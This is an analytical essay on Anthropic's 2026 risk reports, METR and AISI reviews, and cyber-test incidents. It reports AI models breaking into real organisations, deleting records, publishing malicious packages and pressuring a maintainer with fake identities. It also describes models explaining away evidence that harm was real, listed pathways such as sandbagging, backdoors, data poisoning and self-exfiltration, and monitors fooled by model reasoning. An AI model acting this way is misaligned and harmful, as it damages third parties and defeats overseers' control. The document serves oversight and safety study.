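| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage by a model | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development (R&D) in key fields | Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
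| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The second row concerns models that do the work of scientists and engineers so well that a technical field speeds up sharply. Anthropic is most interested in AI research, because faster progress there could bring on many other risks. The third row concerns individuals or small groups with few resources, and the fourth concerns better-equipped teams, who might do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

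The report analyzes some other models more briefly, including Claude Gov, a government version of Sonnet 4.5 that the 2025 pilot did not cover. For each threat, Anthropic also aims to assess both how much risk its own systems add to what other developers already create and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has three threat models, because it groups chemical and biological weapons together. It also replaces the term "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The report covers the period up to 15 July, and its misalignment section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and doesn't plan to release it, so reports tied to public releases could easily have missed it.

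### What the reports help to decide

Anthropic writes these reports under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and expects to publish one every three to six months. The reports follow this schedule and aren't tied to particular releases. Claude Opus 5, for example, came out after 15 July, so customers had it before a company-wide report covered it. Each release still gets a system card, but system cards contain less information about safeguards and overall risk.

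New internal models go through a separate review before staff use them widely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes this review as much shorter, mostly discussions among key people, and based mainly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. As an extra precaution, Anthropic first used Model 2 in places with better controls. Mowshowitz was very happy to see the review but noted that internal deployment might be the most dangerous step, in which case the main assessment should come before it.

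The company-wide reports inform two larger judgements, one of which is whether Anthropic should continue its work at all. In February, it concluded that its "continued AI development and deployment to date pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. The report spends about four pages on these benefits and less than one on the overall determination.

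That conclusion is much broader than the evidence for it. Anthropic had found low risk in four categories of catastrophe, but the harms of its work to society also include fraud, ordinary cyberattacks and anything else short of catastrophe. The benefits may well outweigh all of these harms, but the four ratings aren't enough to establish that. Even across those four categories, the combined risk isn't necessarily low just because each individual risk is.

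The other judgement is whether a model has reached a capability threshold, since Anthropic plans to have certain protections ready by the time one does. For AI research, the threshold is the point at which automation doubles the pace of AI progress. The planned protections include ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble.

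It is less clear what a bad rating would lead to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct on safety. Calvin says version 3 of the policy abandoned Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a rise in the risk rating from "very low" to "low" doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. It could publish a worrying report and still release the model, whereas a railway that rejects a safety case can't run the trains.

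### How the August argument works

The August report treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A model can therefore be misaligned even if its output looks harmless.

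Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe:

1. A model quietly holds back effort across safety research.
2. It undermines specific pieces of safety research.
3. It plants backdoors in code to help later misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of later models.
5. It copies itself out of Anthropic's control and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorised deployment running inside Anthropic.
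7. It undermines research at other well-resourced AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The last two had been missing from the Mythos Preview update in April. Anthropic then breaks the total risk from misalignment into three parts:

Total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI creates on purpose. The first two parts concern misalignment that arises by itself. Anthropic divides the first part further, into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it appears across a broad range of inputs), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It calculates each of these in the same way:

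Risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The report has no actual numbers to put into this formula. It has eight claims instead:

| Claim | Use in the argument |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Supports many of the other claims |
| 2. Known misalignment has low expected harm | First part of the sum |
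| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | First part |
| 4. Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm | First part |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | First part |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | First part |
| 7. "Threat modeling is sufficient" | Second part |
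| 8. Engineered misalignment carries low risk | Third part |

Covert capabilities are abilities that let a model deliberately undermine oversight. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. They depend on it because Anthropic often argues that it has seen no sign of some kind of misalignment, which is good evidence only if the misalignment would have left a sign.

METR (2026) provides some evidence on this point. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred from this that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did. That inference depends on models needing to plan in writing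 that a monitor can read, which is roughly Claim 1.

For reversible harm, Claim 5 relies on Anthropic's expectation that a misaligned model would try many times, that monitors would cover many of the attempts, and that staff would notice at least one and fix the problem. If staff had a 30% chance of noticing each attempt, and the chances were independent, they would have a 97% chance of noticing at least one attempt in ten. A single success may be enough to cause irreversible harm, so Anthropic argues that case separately.

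### Are eight pathways enough?

In the 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues analysed nine pathways and declined to argue that the list was complete. The February report had a short section on "other pathways". By August, the claim that the list was sufficient had become Claim 7, one of the eight claims supporting the conclusion.

This is progress in one respect. An argument about nine pathways gives no information about a tenth, so the pilot left the second part of the sum blank. Claim 7 fills it in with something critics can dispute. But Anthropic gives Claim 7 only about two pages, compared with about twelve for Claim 3. The case for it is that Anthropic thought hard about how misalignment might lead to catastrophe, came up with these pathways, and has a strong argument about each.

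Mowshowitz considers the list useful and even necessary, but rejects the claim that it is sufficient. He argues that ruling out eight routes doesn't rule out everything else. Anthropic wrote its defences with these eight in mind, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would handle a threat it hadn't anticipated. He compares this to testing a model on the examples it was trained on.

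Anthropic has a partial answer, because some of its claims are about the model and would apply to any route to harm. A model that can't hide its actions will have trouble carrying out even a plan that isn't on the list. If Claim 1 is true, the risk from unlisted routes is probably small.

The answer doesn't work as well for Claims 3 and 4. They concern "severe" misalignment, which Anthropic defines as misalignment that could contribute to one of its priority pathways. A tendency that could cause a catastrophe only by a route outside those pathways isn't severe under this definition, so evidence that severe misalignment is unlikely doesn't show that such a tendency is unlikely. The first part of the sum also relies partly on Claim 7, because its argument about irreversible harm considers only pathways 5 and 6 and, according to Mowshowitz, refers back to Claim 7 for support.

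Mowshowitz is therefore right about the logic, but he hasn't shown that the missing risk is large. Anthropic could find out more by asking outsiders to list pathways without seeing its own list, then checking how many of theirs its existing arguments would cover. The section on misalignment names four limitations: stronger covert capabilities than expected, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than expected. It should also say that the list of pathways may be incomplete.

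### Mistakes, smaller harms, later models and cyberattacks

Anthropic's February report counted honest mistakes, but its August definition of misalignment leaves them out. Under that definition, a model that breaks something because it misunderstood the task has failed at the task, but its reasoning may be acceptable.

This makes the argument cleaner but leaves out a real route to catastrophe. Mowshowitz relays an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which a model with nothing wrong in its reasoning carelessly starts other agents or trains a new model, and the result is misaligned. The misaligned system could then follow any of the eight pathways, even though the first model only made an honest mistake.

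Mowshowitz also cites recent events at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says most of the harm was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process, and objects that Anthropic's threat model focuses on harm that a model intends. This may be a little unfair, because Anthropic's definitions count misalignment as "harm-inducing" whether or not the model intends the harm. A model that recklessly damages a training run to get a better score could qualify if a reasonable person would object to its reasoning, but a model that does the same damage through ignorance would not.

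Leaving out harms short of catastrophe is easier to defend. Anthropic says its February report concentrates on a few especially important catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its usage policy and several research teams deal with other harms. For sabotage, the report gives priority to cases that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. A single report on every harm from every model would be unmanageable, so this is a reasonable way to divide the work. It becomes a problem when Anthropic weighs only these risks against the benefits of everything it does.

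The August report also covers misalignment risks only from present models, including the risk that a present model makes a later one misaligned. Mowshowitz would have liked a forecast, but he mostly accepts the choice in a report that is already 186 pages long. An assessment of existing models can use evidence from tests and months of use, while one of future models would be largely guesswork. But an assessment of existing models goes out of date quickly, and this one was already a month old when Anthropic published it.

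Neither report has a separate threat model for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands the reason to be that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but he thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them anyway. Anthropic's position is consistent with the high bar for catastrophe. The reports also cover some hacking under their pathways, since a model might use it to plant a backdoor or escape. But this leaves out criminals who use Claude to attack a hospital, and a model that breaks into another company's systems just to finish a task, as one had already done by August.

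### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic cited greater uncertainty and recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers those incidents in detail. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating out of caution.

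Events that don't fit neatly into any of the eight pathways changed the rating. They don't refute Claim 7, because none of them was a catastrophe, but they were evidence about how models behave and how soon Anthropic notices. It is still awkward for an argument built around a list that the most influential new evidence came from outside it.

Mowshowitz noticed a more basic problem with the overall rating of "very low". In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. The two ratings are consistent only if the words mean different things in different places, which is possible because Anthropic has no strict definition of either. Mowshowitz would have chosen at least "low" overall and was inclined towards "medium".

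Dropping honest mistakes from the category may have hidden part of the increase, as with the Mythos Preview update. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low" in hindsight, but the passage he cites is in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, so it probably refers to that risk instead.

### METR's reviews of the February and August reports

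METR published reviews of sections of these reports in May, October and November 2026. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk each time, but was much less satisfied with the arguments.

The May review, by METR (2026), looked at the February section on automated R&D. Anthropic had argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating R&D. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

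METR's other main objection was to the scope of Anthropic's analysis, which considered full automation of research but overlooked substantial acceleration before that point. Suppose a model does half the work on every project almost instantly. Research then goes twice as fast, even though the model hasn't replaced a single researcher. A survey about whether the model can replace people would not detect this speedup.

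METR describes Anthropic's claim as covering R&D "in any domain". It did not criticize that breadth, and it accepted the conclusion in the same words. The claim is that the risk of catastrophe is very low, so it could still be true if a model automated research in some harmless field. Anthropic's own report mostly refers to "key domains".

METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. As in METR's March review, this evidence came too late to support the original decision. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR considered changes that Anthropic planned to make and still found the support inadequate.

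The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the public version left out made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

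Two people who agree on a rating for different reasons may disagree sharply about the next model. Take some invented figures for Anthropic's formula:

| | Chance of misalignment | Harm if it occurs | Share nobody prevents | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, current model | 2% | 100 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Reviewer, current model | 40% | 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Developer, next model | 2% | 100 | 10% | 0.2 |
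| Reviewer, next model | 40% | 100 | 50% | 20 |

Suppose a developer and a reviewer agree that a model poses little risk. The developer trusts its training and monitoring, while the reviewer trusts neither but thinks the model is too limited to do much harm. When a more capable model arrives, the developer's risk estimate stays the same and the reviewer's rises a hundredfold. METR and Anthropic differ less than this, because Anthropic also relies on limited ability, especially in Claim 1. But a company that cited METR's agreement in support of a more capable model would be using it outside its scope.

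In November, METR reviewed automated R&D again, this time with far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

Both can be true, because Anthropic set the threshold well below the danger it fears most, in which advances in AI speed up further AI research and produce the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year. Anthropic believed AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace.

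That is hard to check, because the threshold counts only the acceleration that automation caused. On an index of model capability, the Mythos models were several months ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic didn't think AI had caused the jump. Testing this would require knowing how quickly the same researchers would have progressed without AI.

Anthropic's other evidence came from a test of whether models could find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved. The test excluded problems that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, so the result is decent evidence that Model 2 could not replace them. But a model might double the pace of research with a much lower score. METR had made a similar objection in May.

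In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR says much of this evidence could reasonably be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore can't check most of METR's reasons for "plausible", though they know why the evidence was redacted.

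Whether the July models crossed the threshold matters more for decisions than the agreement that risk is low. Anthropic planned to have its extra protections ready by the time a model reached the threshold, but Mowshowitz judged in his commentary on the August report that Anthropic was not close to completing them all. If he was right and the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic was already behind its plan.

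### METR's own report and its stated exclusion

In May, METR also published its own company-level assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The report is about rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's permission or control. According to a summary by the linked-data site URIBurner, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust.

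METR chose to study rogue deployments, so it explicitly excluded indirect undermining of human control. One practical argument for this choice is that a rogue deployment is a fairly definite event, so investigators can ask what an agent would need to start one and whether anyone would notice. It is much harder to tell when slightly worse safety research or slightly slanted advice has weakened human control.

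The exclusion is large. METR's subject is close to Anthropic's pathways 5 and 6, but holding back effort on safety research and undermining government decisions would presumably count as indirect, so METR's finding offers little support for Anthropic's claims about the indirect pathways. However, METR doesn't claim that rogue deployment can serve as a proxy for all other threats, so its conclusion doesn't need an equivalent of Claim 7.

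URIBurner's summary of the report kept the exclusion, placed it right beside the main finding, and described indirect undermining as a significant risk that remained uncharacterised.

Press coverage of Anthropic's August report was less careful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* said that most coverage led with the misalignment rating, and argued that the filter gap was more serious. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) said that the report had two risk categories, one for catastrophic harms such as biological weapons and another for "smaller hazards". In fact, the report's second threat model is automated R&D, and Anthropic deliberately left smaller hazards out.

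## Anthropic's security tests and contractor traffic: settings the safeguards did not cover

When Anthropic releases a model to the public, it uses safeguards in addition to training, including classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited material. An argument that a model is safe because of its classifiers holds only where the classifiers run. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed two settings where they did not. It had deliberately switched off the cyber classifiers for security tests, during which its models broke into real organisations' systems. It had also failed to run its biological misuse classifiers on conversations with contractors for eleven months.

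### Four tests with an open connection

Before deciding how to release a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a common type of test, called capture-the-flag, the model has to retrieve secret information from a machine on a fictional network. Anthropic turns off the cyber safeguards for these tests to find out what the model can do without them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), turning them off is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

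That condition was load-bearing, and it failed in some tests built by Irregular, an outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, a misconfiguration had left the connection open, which Anthropic put down to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither of them knew. Anthropic later described four incidents, covering seven test runs:

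| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
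| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Stated repeatedly that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Decided at first that it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later, when it also stopped all cyber evaluations. The next day, it found three of the four incidents in a search of 141,006 runs.

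Those three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Events this rare are easy to miss, and Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. If it had reviewed a random 10% of them, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been 47%.

The search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet, although its beliefs about internet access had just proved unreliable. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across another set of tests that had also been online. One of them contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

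Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan looked for signs of an internet connection, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, because it didn't depend on a list of the tests that were supposed to be online.

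A record of outgoing network traffic would have had the same advantage, and somebody could have checked it months earlier. US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, he complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question.

### From an operational failure to misalignment

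In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told there was no internet access, so it arguably had good reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise.

After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this judgement. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

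The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. When Anthropic showed individual signs to fresh copies of the model without the task history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

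Anthropic then built a simulated test with a similar trap, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because the test was simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

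The models misbehaved, but they kept to the exercise, pursued no goals of their own and did not try to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to misbehave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack.

The new diagnosis weakens the part of any release argument that relies on alignment, because the model carries its tendency to reason away evidence of harm into every setting. If the only fault had been an open connection, Anthropic could have closed it and left its other arguments unchanged. The pre-release audit had found no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

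The evidence better supports the part of the argument that relies on safeguards. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a generally released model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers that supervise Claude Code when it works without step-by-step approval would have blocked two. So an argument for releasing Fable 5 behind its classifiers could be sound even though a model without them had attacked real companies, but that argument would not apply to the tests.

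A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, did worse. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic could therefore have extended this kind of monitoring to every test and still missed the most worrying case.

### A British test with deliberate access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in late July. AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, rather than through a misconfiguration, so that the models could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as was standard in its security tests.

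AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

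In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

AISI's 21% isn't comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because AISI gave every run a working connection and the same hard challenge, while Anthropic searched a large and varied collection of tests. Some of AISI's prompts also had a fault that made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means. This may have pushed agents towards other methods, although they sometimes misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

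AISI's runs were also not fully independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. An argument that considers one run at a time would leave out this help from earlier runs.

AISI had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it for earlier generations of models. By its own account, it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The decision became outdated, like the skating clerk's morning forecast in the first section, which was wrong by the afternoon. Checking the configuration wouldn't have helped, because it was what AISI intended.

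AISI caught the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. The misbehaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The monitoring was not designed to watch tests, but it didn't depend on what anyone believed the agent was doing.

AISI's researchers then examined whether Mythos 5 had really mistaken the maintainer for a simulated character. During long tasks, a model's history is periodically condensed into a summary so that it can keep working. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

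With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This weakens any safety argument that uses a model's answers as evidence of its conduct. A developer could ask Mythos 5 whether it would be wrong to attack this maintainer, get the right answer, and learn little about what the model would do ten hours into a difficult task. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said the attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

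The experiments started from an attack already under way, and the researchers simulated everything that followed. The results show how hard it is to stop Mythos 5 once an attack has begun, but they are less informative about how often it would start one.

### New conditions for testing

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the changes that followed. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while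 it built a similar classifier for them.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- Tests should run without internet access by default, and someone should verify this before every evaluation.
- Before a series of tests, the model itself should try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
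- The tester should confirm that the challenge has a solution within its scope.
- A monitor that knows the scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout, and end any run that goes outside it.

Another rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is an assumption about the environment, and it was false in the Irregular tests. Anthropic and Irregular had not checked this assumption but gave it to the model as fact, and the model then used it to explain away what it found. The first sentence still works as an instruction even if the connection is open.

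These rules work much like the conditions in a railway safety case. They replace the argument based on released safeguards with one specific to the test: the model cannot get out, has less reason to try, and will be stopped if it does try. This argument shouldn't depend on the model's good behaviour. After its own incident, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

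The rules may cause tests to understate a model's abilities, because real attackers have internet access and a model in a sealed environment does not. If a developer uses the result to argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities, the argument covers only the model without internet access, a version nobody plans to release. AISI is trying to keep its tests somewhat realistic through finer control over what agents can reach, and it now requires a justification for each decision to grant access. Anthropic also allows exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

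### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The second gap involved contractor traffic, not hacking or an unreleased test environment. Developers pay many people to talk to models and judge their answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic gets some of this feedback through platforms that give contractors access to Claude.

Anthropic's classifiers for biological misuse are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, which cites Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the classifiers did not run on any of the traffic through the feedback platforms between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

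The gap apparently came from a single software flag meant only for internal use, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a story for the Russian technology site iXBT. The flag turned off logging as well as blocking, and Anthropic did not discover this until April 2026.

If so, the missing logs probably helped the gap last. A company that blocks nothing can still notice dangerous requests afterwards if it keeps logs. Without blocking or logs, the contractor platforms would have produced no alarms whatever people asked, so the absence of alarms would not have been evidence that there was no misuse. It would also be harder to establish later what the contractors had asked and how the models had answered, because any review would need another source, such as conversations that the platforms had kept.

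The gap had existed for about nine months when Anthropic published its February risk report. The report set out to evaluate the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's AI systems in general, and it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". To the extent that this rating relied on classifiers, it assumed that they ran wherever someone might ask for help with a weapon. That assumption was already false when Anthropic published the rating, whereas AISI's decision about internet access went out of date only after it was made.

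Anthropic later changed the February rating to "low". The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written for security professionals, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and links it to the disclosure of the gap.

Whether one step on the scale is enough depends on who might have used the gap. Suppose a service has 50 million users and a classifier that stops 95% of dangerous requests. If the classifier doesn't run for 50,000 of those users, and dangerous users are spread evenly, the share of dangerous requests that get through rises from 5% to about 5.1%, which would hardly justify a new rating.

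Dangerous people may not be spread evenly between contractors and other users, though. Someone who knew about the gap could have signed up as a contractor and faced no classifier. Few people can have known, given that Anthropic didn't, but a contractor could have found out by asking a forbidden question and getting an answer. The model's own training to refuse might still have stopped them, but developers use classifiers because they don't want to depend on that training alone.

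Another reason for the lower confidence, largely separate from these 50,000 people, is that Anthropic believed for eleven months that a safeguard was working where it was not. Anyone who had trusted its account of where the classifiers ran should then have considered other gaps more likely, including ones nobody has found yet.

### Had anyone argued that these settings were safe?

A rating of the risk from a company's AI systems includes the systems that contractors use, unless the company says otherwise. Anthropic's risk rating therefore covered the contractor platforms, which made the rating broader than the evidence for it.

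The security tests are a less clear case. Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk also applied to the whole company, but they concerned catastrophes, so four break-ins, which fall far short of one, don't contradict them. Much of the argument behind the ratings was about monitoring, which in April mostly meant monitoring coding agents inside the company. Anthropic's August report has separate sections on monitoring and sandboxing during training and evaluations, so its argument covered tests at least partly. But two weeks after publishing it, Anthropic wrote that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

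None of these arguments was meant to show that a test would not harm a third party. A company focused on catastrophe can easily overlook this question, and so can one focused on releases, because testing happens before release. Yet the tests were among the most dangerous things Anthropic did with its models. It removed the safeguards from a highly capable model, told it to attack a target, and left it to work for 10 to 34 hours.

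Different checks would have revealed each gap:

| Setting | What people assumed | A check that would have shown the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular's tests | The environment had no internet connection | Try to reach an outside website from inside it before each test |
| AISI's test | Agents would use the internet only to get tools | Reconsider the decision for each more capable model |
| Contractor conversations | The biological classifiers were running | Send a harmless phrase that they should block, by every route to the model |

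Two of these checks would take minutes. It is harder to know that a setting exists and needs a check, which is a reason to keep an inventory. An appendix to the February report lists all Claude models by release date, but a list of models could not have exposed the contractor gap, because the same model can have classifiers on one route and none on another. A useful inventory would list every route to a model, including those for staff, contractors, testers and partners. For each route, it would name the safeguards that should be on and the person who checks them.

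Even that would fail if people filled it in from memory. In March 2026, Anthropic would have entered "no internet access" for Irregular's tests and "classifiers on" for the contractors, and both would have been wrong. The entries need to come from measurement. For the contractors, Anthropic could have compared the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers checked. The difference would have averaged about 400,000 a day, since 133 million exchanges went unchecked over eleven months.

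Anthropic is now building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, a problem similar to the one with the flag. It is also writing rules for partners with access to Mythos 5. These partners are not testers, and their version of the model has no cyber safeguards. The finding that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents therefore gives no assurance about what Mythos 5 might do on the partners' systems.

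## The York proposal to argue about the whole system

A list of every route to a model might have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Safety engineers associated with the University of York think a safety case should begin with this kind of information, including where people use a system, what they use it for, and who could get hurt. Most safety cases for frontier AI begin instead with what a model can do.

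*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what a safety case for a whole system would contain. A year later Habli, with Shaun Feakins and Phillip Morgan, criticised the existing cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and sketched a replacement. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have written several of the narrower cases and have decent reasons for starting with a limited scope.

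### From a fair deployment down to a model

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one links its social, ethical and technical parts, so that a reader can trace a figure in a test report to the harm it relates to. A grounded one follows established safety engineering practice, which starts from hazards in a particular context.

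The argument has four layers:

| Layer | Main claim |
| --- | --- |
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected |
| System | The whole system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life" |
| Model with a specific purpose | The model meets the safety requirements that the system layer gives it |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes |

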